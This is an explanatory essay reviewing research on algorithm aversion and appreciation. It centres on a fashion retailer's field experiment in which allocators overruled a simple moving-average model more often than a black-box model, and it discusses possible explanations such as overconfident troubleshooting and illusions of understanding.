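# Algorithm aversion and the overruling of models by people who understand them

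## What is algorithm aversion, and what does it mean to understand an algorithm?

At a clothing retailer, an employee called an allocator decides each week how many units of each product to send to each store. At some companies, software recommends a number, but the allocator can send a different one or ignore the software. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in the journal *Management Science*, most algorithms enter the workplace this way, as systems whose recommendations a person can accept, adjust or reject. To override, or overrule, a recommendation is to reject or change it before acting. Adherence is how closely the final decision follows the recommendation.

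Statistical formulas have a long record of forecasting better than people. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 and found that the formulas did better, and a later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour put their average advantage at about 10%. People often prefer the human forecaster anyway. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) trace this history in *Algorithm Aversion*, the name they give to this preference.

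Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's advice even when that advice is at least as good as the alternative. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people follow a system's output without checking it enough. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that writers also speak of aversion when nobody knows whether the algorithm is better, and even when people are better, in which case rejecting the algorithm looks sensible. So an override does not by itself prove aversion. The allocator may have private information, meaning useful facts that the model does not use, such as that roadworks will close the street outside the store next week.

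### Losing faith after an error

Dietvorst and his co-authors wanted to know when people reject a better forecaster. Their first study asked 361 people to act as admissions officers at a business school. Participants saw eight facts about each real applicant, including admissions test score, interview quality and parents' education, and forecast the percentile the student later reached among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

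The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before the paid stage, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the results. A third saw its own forecasts and the model's side by side, and a control group went straight to the paid stage. Everyone then made a single choice, covering all ten paid forecasts, between having their own forecasts or the model's determine their bonus. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

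Every group could expect to do better by choosing the model. In the three studies that used this task, people's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's. In two others, where participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, their error was nearly double the model's. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In the smaller airline study, with 410 participants, this last difference could be due to chance, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036.

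In the first study, people who had watched the model make forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Confidence in their own forecasts differed less, from 2.70 in the control group to 2.47 among people who had just seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

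In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, and the human average was 2. Both fell far short of these expectations, but people turned away only from the model as a result. Participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast, so a belief that only humans could be exactly right doesn't explain why people chose the human.

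This is good evidence about one kind of decision, but an allocator's decision differs from it in two ways. Participants made a single all-or-nothing choice in advance, whereas an allocator can follow the software one day, ignore it the next and go halfway the day after. Participants also knew little about how the model worked. They knew which facts went into it, that it was based on data from hundreds of past students, and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, but they never saw the formula.

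### Measuring adherence

A company's records normally hold the recommendation and the final decision, and from these an analyst can work out two things. The override rate is the share of recommendations that the employee changed. The distance from the recommendation shows how large the changes were, in units or in per cent. Neither figure captures what the employee would have done without any software, and for that reason laboratory researchers ask people for an estimate, show them the advice, and then ask again. They can then calculate:

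weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an allocator would have sent 10 units to a store. The software recommends 20, and the allocator sends 14. The weight on advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4, because the allocator moved 40% of the way to the recommendation. The company's records show an override of 6 units. A colleague who would have sent 18 sees the same recommendation and still sends 18. The records show an override of only 2 units, so the colleague looks more compliant than the allocator, despite having a weight on advice of zero.

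The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, and researchers usually trim results below 0 or above 1. The best score also depends on how good the adviser is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that when the advice comes from one person picked at random, the most accurate policy is generally to average it with one's own estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. The ideal weight is closer to 1 for an adviser much better than oneself, and closer to 0 for a bad one.

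### Appreciation before any error

Logg and her co-authors used this measure to test whether people rely more or less on the same advice when they believe an algorithm produced it. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that the figure came from other participants, others that it came from an algorithm. The weight on advice was 0.30 for the human label and 0.45 for the algorithm label. The gap persisted when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.21 against 0.37), and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.26 against 0.38).

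A group of 119 researchers, recruited largely through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, predicted the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected human advice to beat algorithmic advice by 14 percentage points, but it lost by about 11.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had Dietvorst's control groups, who also tended to favour the model or be indifferent. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, again without showing anyone past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people tied their bonus to the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but people trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's.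 When someone overrides an algorithm, some of what looks like aversion may therefore be ordinary trust in their own judgment, which would have led them to resist human advice too.

Even when people show algorithm appreciation, they fall well short of fully using the algorithm's advice. In another experiment, the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to replace their own guesses with its figure, but they moved their guesses about a third of the way toward it.

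Logg and colleagues compared 70 practised forecasters who worked in American national security with 301 lay participants on the photograph and on three forecasts, about Tesla's deliveries, sanctions after a cyber attack and the start of Britain's exit from the European Union. The lay people again gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, which made their forecasts less accurate. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, a squared error that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the lay people were more accurate than the professionals with algorithmic advice.

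That result deserves some caution because it rests on only three forecasts, and on the cyber question the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The two groups differed in much besides experience, since the professionals were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men. The professionals were not full-time forecasters either, and rated how often they forecast at work at 3.7 out of 7. They also discounted human advice, so the experiment shows experienced people resisting advice in general, which is broader than algorithm aversion. The finding is still awkward for any company that relies on its most experienced staff to decide when to follow a system.

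### When each tendency prevails

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider whether AI seems more capable than a human at a task and whether the task calls for treating someone as an individual. When AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, people preferred the AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred the human by an average of 0.50. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's future sales but are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because those tasks seem personal, even though AI can do them as well as people or better.

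These averages combine very mixed results. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, four out of five new studies of the favourable kind should find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so a fair number would still find aversion. A panel of coders rated capability and personal treatment, and participants in a given study may have seen the task differently. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which they argue often depends on how researchers study the question.

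Deciding how many handbags to send to a store is close to predicting sales. If Qin and colleagues are right, allocators should be fairly well disposed to an algorithm, and a general dislike of machines is a poor first explanation when they overrule one, though appreciation was weaker in studies that measured behavior than in those that measured attitudes. Qin and colleagues also tested other influences, such as whether the AI was a physical robot and how many people in a country use the internet, but none concerned how much participants knew about how the model worked.

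### Simple, explained, and felt to be understood

"Understanding an algorithm" can refer to at least three things, and they come apart easily.

A model with few inputs and few steps is simple regardless of who uses it, but it is still a black box to a user who cannot follow those steps. The algorithm behind the advice in Logg's first experiments was very simple, an average of other people's guesses. But participants who forecast songs or attraction read only that an algorithm had made the estimate, and those who guessed the man's weight read only that it "ran calculations" on earlier participants' estimates. None of them learned that the calculation was an average, so the model was a black box to them.

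Transparency means showing users something about how a model works, such as its inputs, its weights or the reasons for a recommendation. Designers and employers choose what to show, and they can list the inputs of a complicated model, such as a neural network, or withhold those of a simple one. Transparency can also be partial, as it was for Dietvorst's participants, who knew the inputs but not the weights.

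Users may also feel that they understand an algorithm, whether or not they do. Sunstein and Gaffe use the example of navigation apps. Most drivers have some sense that the app predicts travel times from live traffic data, and because of this they overrule it when they think they know a faster road. They are sometimes right, but a rough idea of where the data come from is not enough to tell which of today's routes the app has got wrong.

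A model is interpretable if its user can follow the steps from its inputs to its recommendation. This requires a simple enough model, enough explanation, and a user with the necessary skill. People can feel that they understand a model without any of these. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a researcher who compares a simple model whose workings are visible with a complicated one whose workings are hidden has probably changed all three conditions at once, and cannot tell from the result alone which of them influenced people.

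### Why transparency looked like the remedy

Many people expected, with some reason, that showing users how a model works would make them readier to follow it. Sunstein and Gaffe argue that people have a sense of where human advice comes from and why the adviser gives it, whereas an algorithm's advice can seem arbitrary, which makes people hesitate to act on it however good its record. They cite work by Michael Yeomans and colleagues on an algorithm that predicts which jokes a person will find funny, and does so better than the person's friends and family. People distrust it at first because software has no sense of humour. Once they better understand that it works by matching their tastes to those of many others, they become more willing to use it.

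Participants in Dietvorst's studies thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model was better at weighing information consistently. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that teaching people why consistent weights matter might reduce aversion. Logg and colleagues mention that if algorithms usually do well, knowing more about them ought to raise people's opinion of them. The introduction to the *Management Science* issue lists well-timed transparency, more user control and a better interface among the things that can reduce aversion.

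Sunstein and Gaffe also cite an experiment by Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova, in which letting people choose the method for training a model reduced aversion about as much as letting them adjust its output. They take this as support for the idea that understanding an algorithm reduces aversion to it. The result seems to be at least as much about control, since people can choose a training method without learning how the finished model produces a number.

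The same authors also had doubts about transparency. Dietvorst and colleagues noted that it might put people off by making it obvious that the algorithm will err. Logg and colleagues thought that technical detail might raise more worries than it settles, especially for people uneasy with numbers. Sunstein and Gaffe raised the most interesting doubt, that even if transparency works, someone who understands an algorithm well enough to trust it may also feel qualified to say when it is wrong. Something like this seems to have happened at the fashion company Tapestry, where staff overruled a simple model more often than a black box.

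## What happened when a fashion retailer's staff used a simple model and a black box?

Tapestry, a New York company, owned the brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman at the time of the experiment. To maximize sales, its allocators had to get the right number of items into the right stores at the right time. If a store receives too few handbags, it runs out (a stockout) and some customers leave without buying. A store that receives too many holds stock that another store could have sold.

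DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, compared a simple model with a black box, both of which recommended quantities to these allocators. Allocators accepted the black box's recommendations more readily, and their decisions were better when they used it. Earlier research had suggested that staff would more readily accept recommendations from a model they could understand.

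### How the two models worked

The simple model was a weighted moving average of sales over the previous three weeks. Such an average multiplies each week's sales by a weight, usually largest for the latest week, and adds up the results.

Here is an invented example. A store sold 4 handbags last week, 6 the week before and 2 the week before that. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast for next week is:

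(0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 2) = 4.2

If the store has none left, the model recommends sending 4.

An allocator who expected a quiet week can check the forecast by hand and will notice the 6. Perhaps a tour group came in that week. The allocator decides that this won't happen again, replaces the 6 with a 3 (the average of the other two weeks), gets a new forecast of 3.3 and ships 3 handbags.

The explanation may be right. If the allocator knows that a tour group came in, that private information is a good reason to give those sales less weight. But an allocator who remembers snow in the week when the store sold 2 could just as easily replace that figure with a 5, get 4.8 and ship 5. The variation may also be due to chance. If demand averages 4 a week and customers arrive independently of one another, chance alone will produce demand of 6 or more in about 21% of weeks and 2 or fewer in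 about 24%, so nearly half of all weeks would look odd enough to prompt an explanation.

Explaining away a chance result reduces sales. Suppose demand really does average 4 handbags. If the allocator sends 4, there is a 37% chance that customers will want more than the store has, and the store sells 3.22 on average. If the allocator sends 3, that chance rises to 57% and average sales fall to 2.65.

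The black box was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. In an MIT Sloan article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown describes it as pattern-based rather than hypothesis-driven. A moving average starts from a person's hypothesis, here that the last three weeks are a good guide to the next one. A machine-learning model uses past data to find which combinations of inputs tend to come before high or low sales. If the black box recommended 7 handbags for the invented store, the allocator might guess that a coming holiday had affected the number, but could not trace how it had or redo the calculation without it.

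### What the experiment found

Allocators received recommendations from the simple model for half of their decisions and from the black box for the other half. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements, so the allocators did not accept the black box merely because it matched what they already thought. Staff could trace the simple model's recommendations back through explicit rules. They could not do this with the black box, but they knew that colleagues had helped develop and test it.

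Overall, allocators were more willing to accept the black box's recommendations than the simple model's. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* reports that reviewing the simple model's workings led allocators "to sometimes overrule" it.

The researchers judged performance by stockouts, units sold and revenue. According to Brown, when the two models performed similarly, overruling the simple one led to worse results on all three.

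Those three results are much weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because a stockout means lost sales and lost sales mean lost revenue. All three also improve when a store receives more stock. In the invented example, suppose that the allocator was right about the tour group and demand averages 3. Shipping 4 handbags would still sell more than shipping 3 (2.7 on average, compared with 2.3), although it would also leave more unsold (1.3, compared with 0.7). A store-by-store comparison would therefore make the allocator's sound correction look like a mistake. Adding up revenue across all stores largely avoids this problem, because a handbag held back from one store can sell in another.

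DeStefano and colleagues limit their claim to conditions of "high perceived uncertainty", when decision makers feel unsure about what will happen. They also write that use of the black box was "associated with" higher acceptance and better performance, which stops short of saying that hiding a model's workings caused either. This caution is appropriate because the black box also differed from the simple model in other ways.

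### What else differed between the models

The two models that Tapestry's staff used differed in three ways. Users could follow the workings of the simple model but not those of the black box. The black box also used a long sales history with promotions and holidays, and colleagues had helped to build it. Nobody at Tapestry tried a simple model that colleagues had helped to build, or a black box from an outside supplier.

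Assigning decisions to the models at random would stop the black box from getting all the easy products, but it would not solve this problem, because every decision made with the black box would still come with the extra information and the colleagues' involvement.

The difference in the models' data could explain the result even if the allocators were not overconfident. Someone who knows that one model uses three weeks of sales, while the other uses sixteen weeks plus promotions and holidays, has a good reason to trust the one that uses more data.

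The difference between the models also changes what an allocator can usefully add. Suppose next Sunday is Mother's Day and the store always sells more handbags that week. The simple model doesn't include the holiday, so the allocator should send more handbags than it recommends. The black box already includes it, so an allocator who raised its figure for the same reason might be counting Mother's Day twice. A sensible allocator would therefore overrule the simple model more often than the black box, and would often be right.

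Brown reports that the researchers think allocators accepted the black box more readily both because colleagues had helped develop it and because the allocators could not pick apart its reasoning. The researchers may well be right. But to show that both were needed, a company would also have to try each without the other, for example by telling only some staff that colleagues had tested the black box.

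Allocators may also be more likely to overrule a model when it disagrees with them by more. An allocator who planned to send 5 handbags may accept a recommendation of 6 but reject one of 9. Both of Tapestry's models conflicted with allocators' first judgements, but if one differed by more, staff might have overruled it more often for that reason alone. Weight on advice, unlike a simple count of accepted recommendations, adjusts for the size of the disagreement.

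### Comparing cases where the models did equally well

The black box had more information to draw on, so it might have made better recommendations. Allocators who used it would then have done better even if they treated both models the same way. Looking only at cases where the models performed about equally is a reasonable way to address this. If the final decisions in those cases were still worse with the simple model, the likely cause is what allocators did to the recommendations.

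This makes the result on performance more convincing, but it does not remove the effects of colleagues' involvement or of what staff believed about the two models. Staff knew who had helped to build the black box whether or not it was doing better that week. Allocators also have to decide before the sales come in, and may reasonably expect less from the model with less information, even in a week when it does just as well.

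Two models can also be equally accurate on average and still make different kinds of mistake. In this invented example, both models miss by an average of 2 handbags a week:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Holiday week | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers want | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | |
| Simple model forecasts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Black box forecasts | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

An allocator who knows about the holiday can raise the simple model's last figure to 10, which cuts its average miss from 2 to 0.5. The black box's forecasts have no equally obvious correction. Allocators should therefore overrule the simple model more often here, even though the two models are equally accurate on average.

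In the cases compared, overruling the simple model made results worse, so Tapestry's allocators do not seem to have made many useful corrections of this kind. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that they overruled the simple model because they knew better.

The comparison may be weaker evidence against the value of allocators' knowledge than it first appears. The two models are most likely to perform alike in ordinary weeks, when there is no promotion or holiday for the black box to take into account. Allocators' knowledge of coming events is also least useful in those weeks, so a comparison weighted towards them gives allocators little chance to show what they know.

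How an analyst picks the cases also matters. If a simple model is usually the worse of the two, overruling it usually helps. But overruling it will tend to do harm on the occasions when it happens to do well, so an analyst who looks only at those occasions will make a sensible habit look like a mistake. The analyst can avoid this bias by choosing cases from earlier sales records, before allocators have made any of the decisions under study, rather than from the results of the experiment.

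Showing that allocators overruled a model more often does not show that they did worse as a result. The experiment controlled which model produced a recommendation, but allocators chose which recommendations to overrule. They may have stepped in mostly when demand was hard to predict, such as for a new design, and those products could have run out more often whatever anyone did. Comparing overruled recommendations with accepted ones would then make the overrides look more harmful than they were. Comparing all the decisions made with one model against all those made with the other avoids this problem, as long as the two sets of products were alike to begin with.

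Sales records also make some overrides easier to judge than others. If the model recommends 4 handbags, the allocator sends 6 and the store sells 5, following the model would have lost a sale. If the allocator cuts the same recommendation to 3 and the store sells all 3, the records do not show whether a fourth customer wanted one. When a store runs out after such a cut, an analyst has to estimate the lost sales, for instance from sales at similar stores.

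### What one company can show

The experiment has advantages over laboratory studies of algorithm aversion. Allocators were doing their own jobs, with products they dealt with every week, and their decisions affected what the company sold. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, they could also accept one recommendation and overrule the next.

The result shows that making a model simple and easy to follow does not guarantee that staff will accept it more readily than a black box. A manager who chooses a simpler model only to win staff over could lose some accuracy without gaining their acceptance. The result is much less useful to a manager deciding whether to hide the workings of a model that staff already use. Hiding them would change only what staff could see and leave the model's information and history the same, and Tapestry did not test that change.

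It is also hard to tell how common the pattern is. Fashion demand is unusually uncertain, and one company's allocators share managers, training and past experience with software. If earlier software had worked badly, they might have looked harder for faults in any model they could check. Their respect for the colleagues who worked on the black box could also have mattered, and allocators at another company might not have respected the people chosen for that work.

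A large number of decisions does not solve this problem. One allocator who distrusts moving averages can overrule hundreds of recommendations, and all of those overrides reflect one person's opinion. The strength of the evidence depends on how many allocators behaved this way as well as on how many shipments they decided.

The two models could also have affected each other's results. If stores using different models draw on the same limited stock of a product, larger shipments to one group leave less for the other. The first group then has fewer stockouts partly because the second has more, so the gap between them exaggerates how much the company would gain by using one model everywhere. Assigning each product to a single model avoids most of this problem. However, an allocator who uses both models can still compare them, and a three-week average may look cruder next to a machine-learning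 model than it would on its own.

The paper dates from October 12, 2022, and is still a working paper, so it has not been published in a journal. MIT's *Research & Publications* page for Katherine Kellogg, one of its authors, includes work from as late as February 2026 and still lists it that way. Georgetown University, where co-author Timothy DeStefano is a scholar, announced a *Harvard Business Review* article based on the paper, titled *People May Be More Trusting of AI When They Can't See How It Works*. That title mentions only the AI's hidden workings, although the paper treats colleagues as part of the explanation too.

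DeStefano and colleagues had not expected the result either, and they call it "puzzling". To find out why it happened, they interviewed ten decision makers, two managers, and two of the algorithms' developers.

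## Why would people who understand a model overrule it more often?

DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with those 14 employees. From these they developed the idea of overconfident troubleshooting, in which someone rejects a simple model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand "the inner workings of complex processes".

### From a surprising number to an override

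Brown reports that when the simple model recommended something counterintuitive, allocators tried to find the reasoning behind it and fix what was wrong. They often created a story that connected the model's inputs to its output, and this led them to overrule the model.

Suppose a store sold 3, 3 and 12 scarves in the last three weeks, and a model that weights the weeks equally recommends sending 6. The allocator expected to send about 3 and wonders why the model recommended 6. There are only three numbers to check, and the 12 stands out. That was the first cold week of autumn, so the allocator decides that customers have now bought their scarves and sends 3.

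Each step is reasonable, but the allocator came up with the explanation too easily. The cold week could equally have been the start of the scarf season, in which case even 6 is too few. The allocator never had to choose between the two explanations, because the first one supported the number they already had in mind.

The checking is also one-sided. If the model had recommended 3, the allocator would have had no reason to look at its inputs, even if the model had reached that number by luck. Someone who looks for faults only in surprising recommendations will keep pulling the final number back towards their own forecast. If they find a fault every time, the company ends up with the forecast it would have had without the model.

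A surprising 6 from the black box may be just as unwelcome, but the allocator cannot trace it to any one input, so the search for a fault soon fails. They may even take the surprise as a sign that the number reflects something they missed.

Allocators could still have rejected the black box's advice on a hunch. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024) follows AI developers at Weave, a pseudonym for a large New York fashion company. Vendraminelli also worked on the Tapestry paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Weave's ten allocators divided roughly 5,000 products a week among about 180 stores. Software forecast each store's sales and recommended dividing the stock in proportion, with 20% of a product's units going to a store forecast to make 20% of its sales.

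The allocators often changed these numbers. When a developer asked one of them how to tell when an override was right, the allocator described "a feeling you get after doing this for a while", but also gave much more specific reasons, namely upcoming events and recent marketing campaigns.

The feeling doesn't fit overconfident troubleshooting very well, because the allocator seems to override the model as soon as its output is surprising, without searching the inputs. Hiding a model's workings would do little to prevent such overrides. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes a field study by Liu and colleagues in which drivers on a large ride-sharing platform behaved similarly. They were less likely to follow advice about where to go when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day.

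Interviews can also mislead, because people may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with how they made a decision. An allocator who dislikes the 6 may decide to send 3 and only then notice the cold week. Teaching allocators to test their stories should help if the stories cause the overrides, but if the stories only justify decisions already made, the training would mostly produce better justifications.

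### What do people wrongly think they understand?

Psychologists have a well-known way to measure false feelings of understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and locks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants then wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked, and rated their original understanding again. The second rating was usually lower. The researchers call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and measure it as:

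illusion = rating before explaining − rating after explaining

If someone rates their understanding of a lock at 5, tries to explain how it works and then lowers the rating to 3, their illusion of understanding is 2 points. Ratings fell much less when people described procedures or the plots of films, which suggests that the drop isn't just modesty brought on by a demanding writing task. The illusion was strongest for mechanisms with visible parts. People can see a zip's teeth join and mistake this for knowing why they stay joined.

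This probably does not apply directly to Tapestry's simple model, although its parts were also visible. A weighted moving average takes only a little arithmetic, so an allocator who believed they understood it could probably explain it step by step, and would be right to believe so.

Customers' behavior is much harder to explain than the model. The allocator knows how the 12 scarves entered the average, but not why 12 people bought scarves that week or whether they will do so again. Seeing the model's inputs may make the allocator feel they understand demand when they understand only the calculation. This would be an illusion of explanatory depth about shoppers, and even understanding the model perfectly would not prevent it.

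The researchers' wording fits both readings. Their definition refers to "complex processes", which could include demand, but in a passage that Brown quotes, they write that allocators believed they understood the workings "of the algorithm". The reading about demand seems more likely to me for such a simple model, but the interviews do not settle it.

*The Psychologist* describes experiments on where the feeling of understanding comes from. Participants who thought about a parole decision themselves then felt they understood a human expert's reasoning better, but not an algorithm's. In another experiment, participants felt they understood a radiologist less after considering how they differed from the radiologist, but considering how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. The researchers conclude that people project their own way of deciding onto other people more than onto algorithms.

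A moving average could be an exception, because an allocator without software might also take a rough average of the last few weeks. If allocators see the model as a cruder version of their own method, they may feel entitled to correct it as they would a trainee. This is a guess, since parole and radiology decisions are very different from allocating handbags.

### Explanations that match prior beliefs

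If a company attaches explanations to a black box, users can build a story from those too. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, tested how such explanations affect people's confidence. They ran a field experiment at a public employment agency in a European country from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. A machine-learning algorithm also assessed the risk, using 95 features (facts about the person or the job centre), and the counsellor could keep or override its assessment. Counsellors then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

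At three of the six job centres, counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most to the algorithm's assessment. The researchers identified these with SHAP, a method based on game theory. SHAP calculates a feature's contribution by averaging how much the prediction changes when that feature is added to various combinations of the others. The contributions add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction. For example, if the average risk is 30% and a person's risk is 55%, being over 56 might account for 12 of the extra 25 percentage points, earlier long-term unemployment for 10 and everything else for 3.

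These numbers describe the algorithm, but a counsellor can easily read them as describing the world, as if being over 56 caused 12 points of risk. The numbers are also not very stable, because a feature's contribution can shrink when the developers add a closely related feature.

Wan and colleagues wanted to know whether counsellors grew more confident when the explanation matched what they already believed. They didn't ask the counsellors for their beliefs. Instead, they used a regression to find the features that best predicted counsellors' final assessments, such as age and whether the person received a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases in which the algorithm's top six features included many of these with cases that included few or none:

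effect = (confidence with high overlap − confidence with low overlap, explanation shown) − (the same difference, explanation hidden)

The effect was 0.28 points on the five-point scale when cases with at least four overlapping features were compared with cases that had none. It fell to 0.08 when the comparison cases had at most one overlapping feature, and to 0.03 when they had at most two. As the researchers expected, the effect was largest where the contrast in beliefs was sharpest, but it was not very large in any of the three comparisons.

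Their second analysis is more relevant to overrides. Some features were consistently associated with counsellors raising the algorithm's risk assessment, including being a citizen of a non-EU country and having only a ninth-grade education. When counsellors raised an assessment, seeing at least two such features in the explanation, compared with none, increased their relative confidence by 0.27 points. For features associated with lowering the assessment, such as a college education, the corresponding increase was 0.10 points.

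This pattern is worrying because the algorithm has already used every feature in the explanation. A counsellor who raises the risk estimate because the explanation lists little education may be counting that feature twice, as an allocator might with Mother's Day. The counsellor will also feel more confident after doing so.

The explanations did not always make counsellors more confident. Where the regressions found a clear effect, counsellors were less confident when the explanation had little or no overlap. This counts against the idea that seeing inside a model makes everyone overconfident.

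I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres, of which there were only six, but based their significance tests on individual assessments. They reply that differences between centres would be unlikely to produce an effect that grows with overlap. That is a fair point, but six centres is still a small sample. They also inferred counsellors' beliefs from assessments that counsellors made after seeing the algorithm's. Most importantly for Tapestry, they measured confidence, not whether the explanations led to more overrides or worse ones.

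### Confidence in one's own judgement

People can also overrule a model because they overestimate themselves, whatever they think of the model. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, studied this in an online experiment with 744 people acting as workers and 754 as managers. Workers solved visual puzzles, counted zeros in grids, and then did a job that mixed the two tasks. Managers first saw the results of 20 workers. For further pairs of workers, they knew only each person's gender and scores on the first two tasks, and could either pick the better performers themselves or delegate the choices to an algorithm. Managers earned £2 for a correct hire in a randomly chosen pair.

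The algorithm picked the better worker 67% of the time and the managers 56%, but only 34.1% of managers delegated the decision, compared with 49.8% of those who received feedback on how well they had chosen. The increase came from managers who were better off delegating, and was especially large among those who had overestimated their own record. About half of the managers who received feedback still kept the decision, which was sensible for some of them, since a few managers may well choose better than the algorithm.

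The algorithm itself was simple enough to print. Some of the workers saw this equation before choosing whether a manager or the algorithm should judge them:

predicted job score = 0.33 × puzzle score + 0.39 × counting score − 0.35 if male + 2.6

The algorithm predicts a score of 6.53 for a woman with 6 puzzles and 5 counts, and 6.51 for a man with 7 puzzles and 5 counts, so it hires the woman. Someone who reads the equation might object that the 0.35 deduction for men is too big, and they would be right. Women did do better in the job than men with the same earlier scores, but the algorithm favoured them too much. Managers favoured them too little, and still chose worse than the algorithm did. Finding a fault in a model is therefore a poor reason to prefer one's own judgement, unless one has also checked that judgement for faults.

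Disclosing how the algorithm worked had no significant effect on managers' willingness to delegate. This is evidence against the idea that understanding a model generally makes people less willing to use it. It is weaker evidence against overconfident troubleshooting, because managers had to choose between all of their own decisions and all of the algorithm's, and had no surprising recommendation about a single pair of workers to troubleshoot.

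General overconfidence is also a poor explanation for why allocators treated Tapestry's two models differently. The same allocators used both, and people who overrate their own forecasts should be reluctant to follow either. Overconfidence could explain the gap only if it grew when allocators could see how the model worked or had more opportunity to affect the decision.

### Does knowing more about AI make people warier of it?

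Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. They summarize the result for managers in a *Harvard Business Review* article, quoted in beSpacific's *Why Understanding AI Doesn’t Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It*. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need a human mind, but they did not rate it as more capable or more ethical.

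This differs in important ways from the Tapestry result, although it looks like the same effect on a larger scale. Tully and her co-authors compared people who knew more about AI with people who knew less, whereas each allocator brought the same knowledge of AI to both models. The link they found was also weaker for tasks that do not seem to require distinctively human qualities, which probably include forecasting sales. Still, the black box may have kept some mystique that a three-week average never had. If that is why allocators deferred to it, they would have deferred just as readily to a mysterious model that performed badly.

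### Other reasons to overrule a simple model

People may also overrule a model because they care how they look to others. An allocator who accepts every number from a three-week average may worry about looking lazy or unnecessary, since anyone could do the same. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether people reject good advice for this kind of reason even when nobody else's opinion affects their pay.

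Almog recruited 220 people to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories, saw an AI's answer, and could then switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They could win a bonus that depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won. Half of them also knew that the researcher on the call would compare their use of the AI with the average.

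People who expected this comparison switched to the AI's answer in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds than the other group, which switched in 44%. Their final accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% in the other group. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so the gap came from how they used the advice. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people in this group said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group.

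Almog estimates how bad the substituted answers must have been. If people replaced advice that was 85% accurate in 4.5% of rounds, and lost 2.7 points of accuracy, their own answers in those rounds were right a fraction x of the time, where:

4.5 × 0.85 − 2.7 = 4.5 × x

This gives x = 0.25. The true figure is probably lower, because if the AI was right more than 85% of the time when people agreed with it, it must have been right less than 85% of the time when they disagreed. Either way, people were giving up much better answers than their own.

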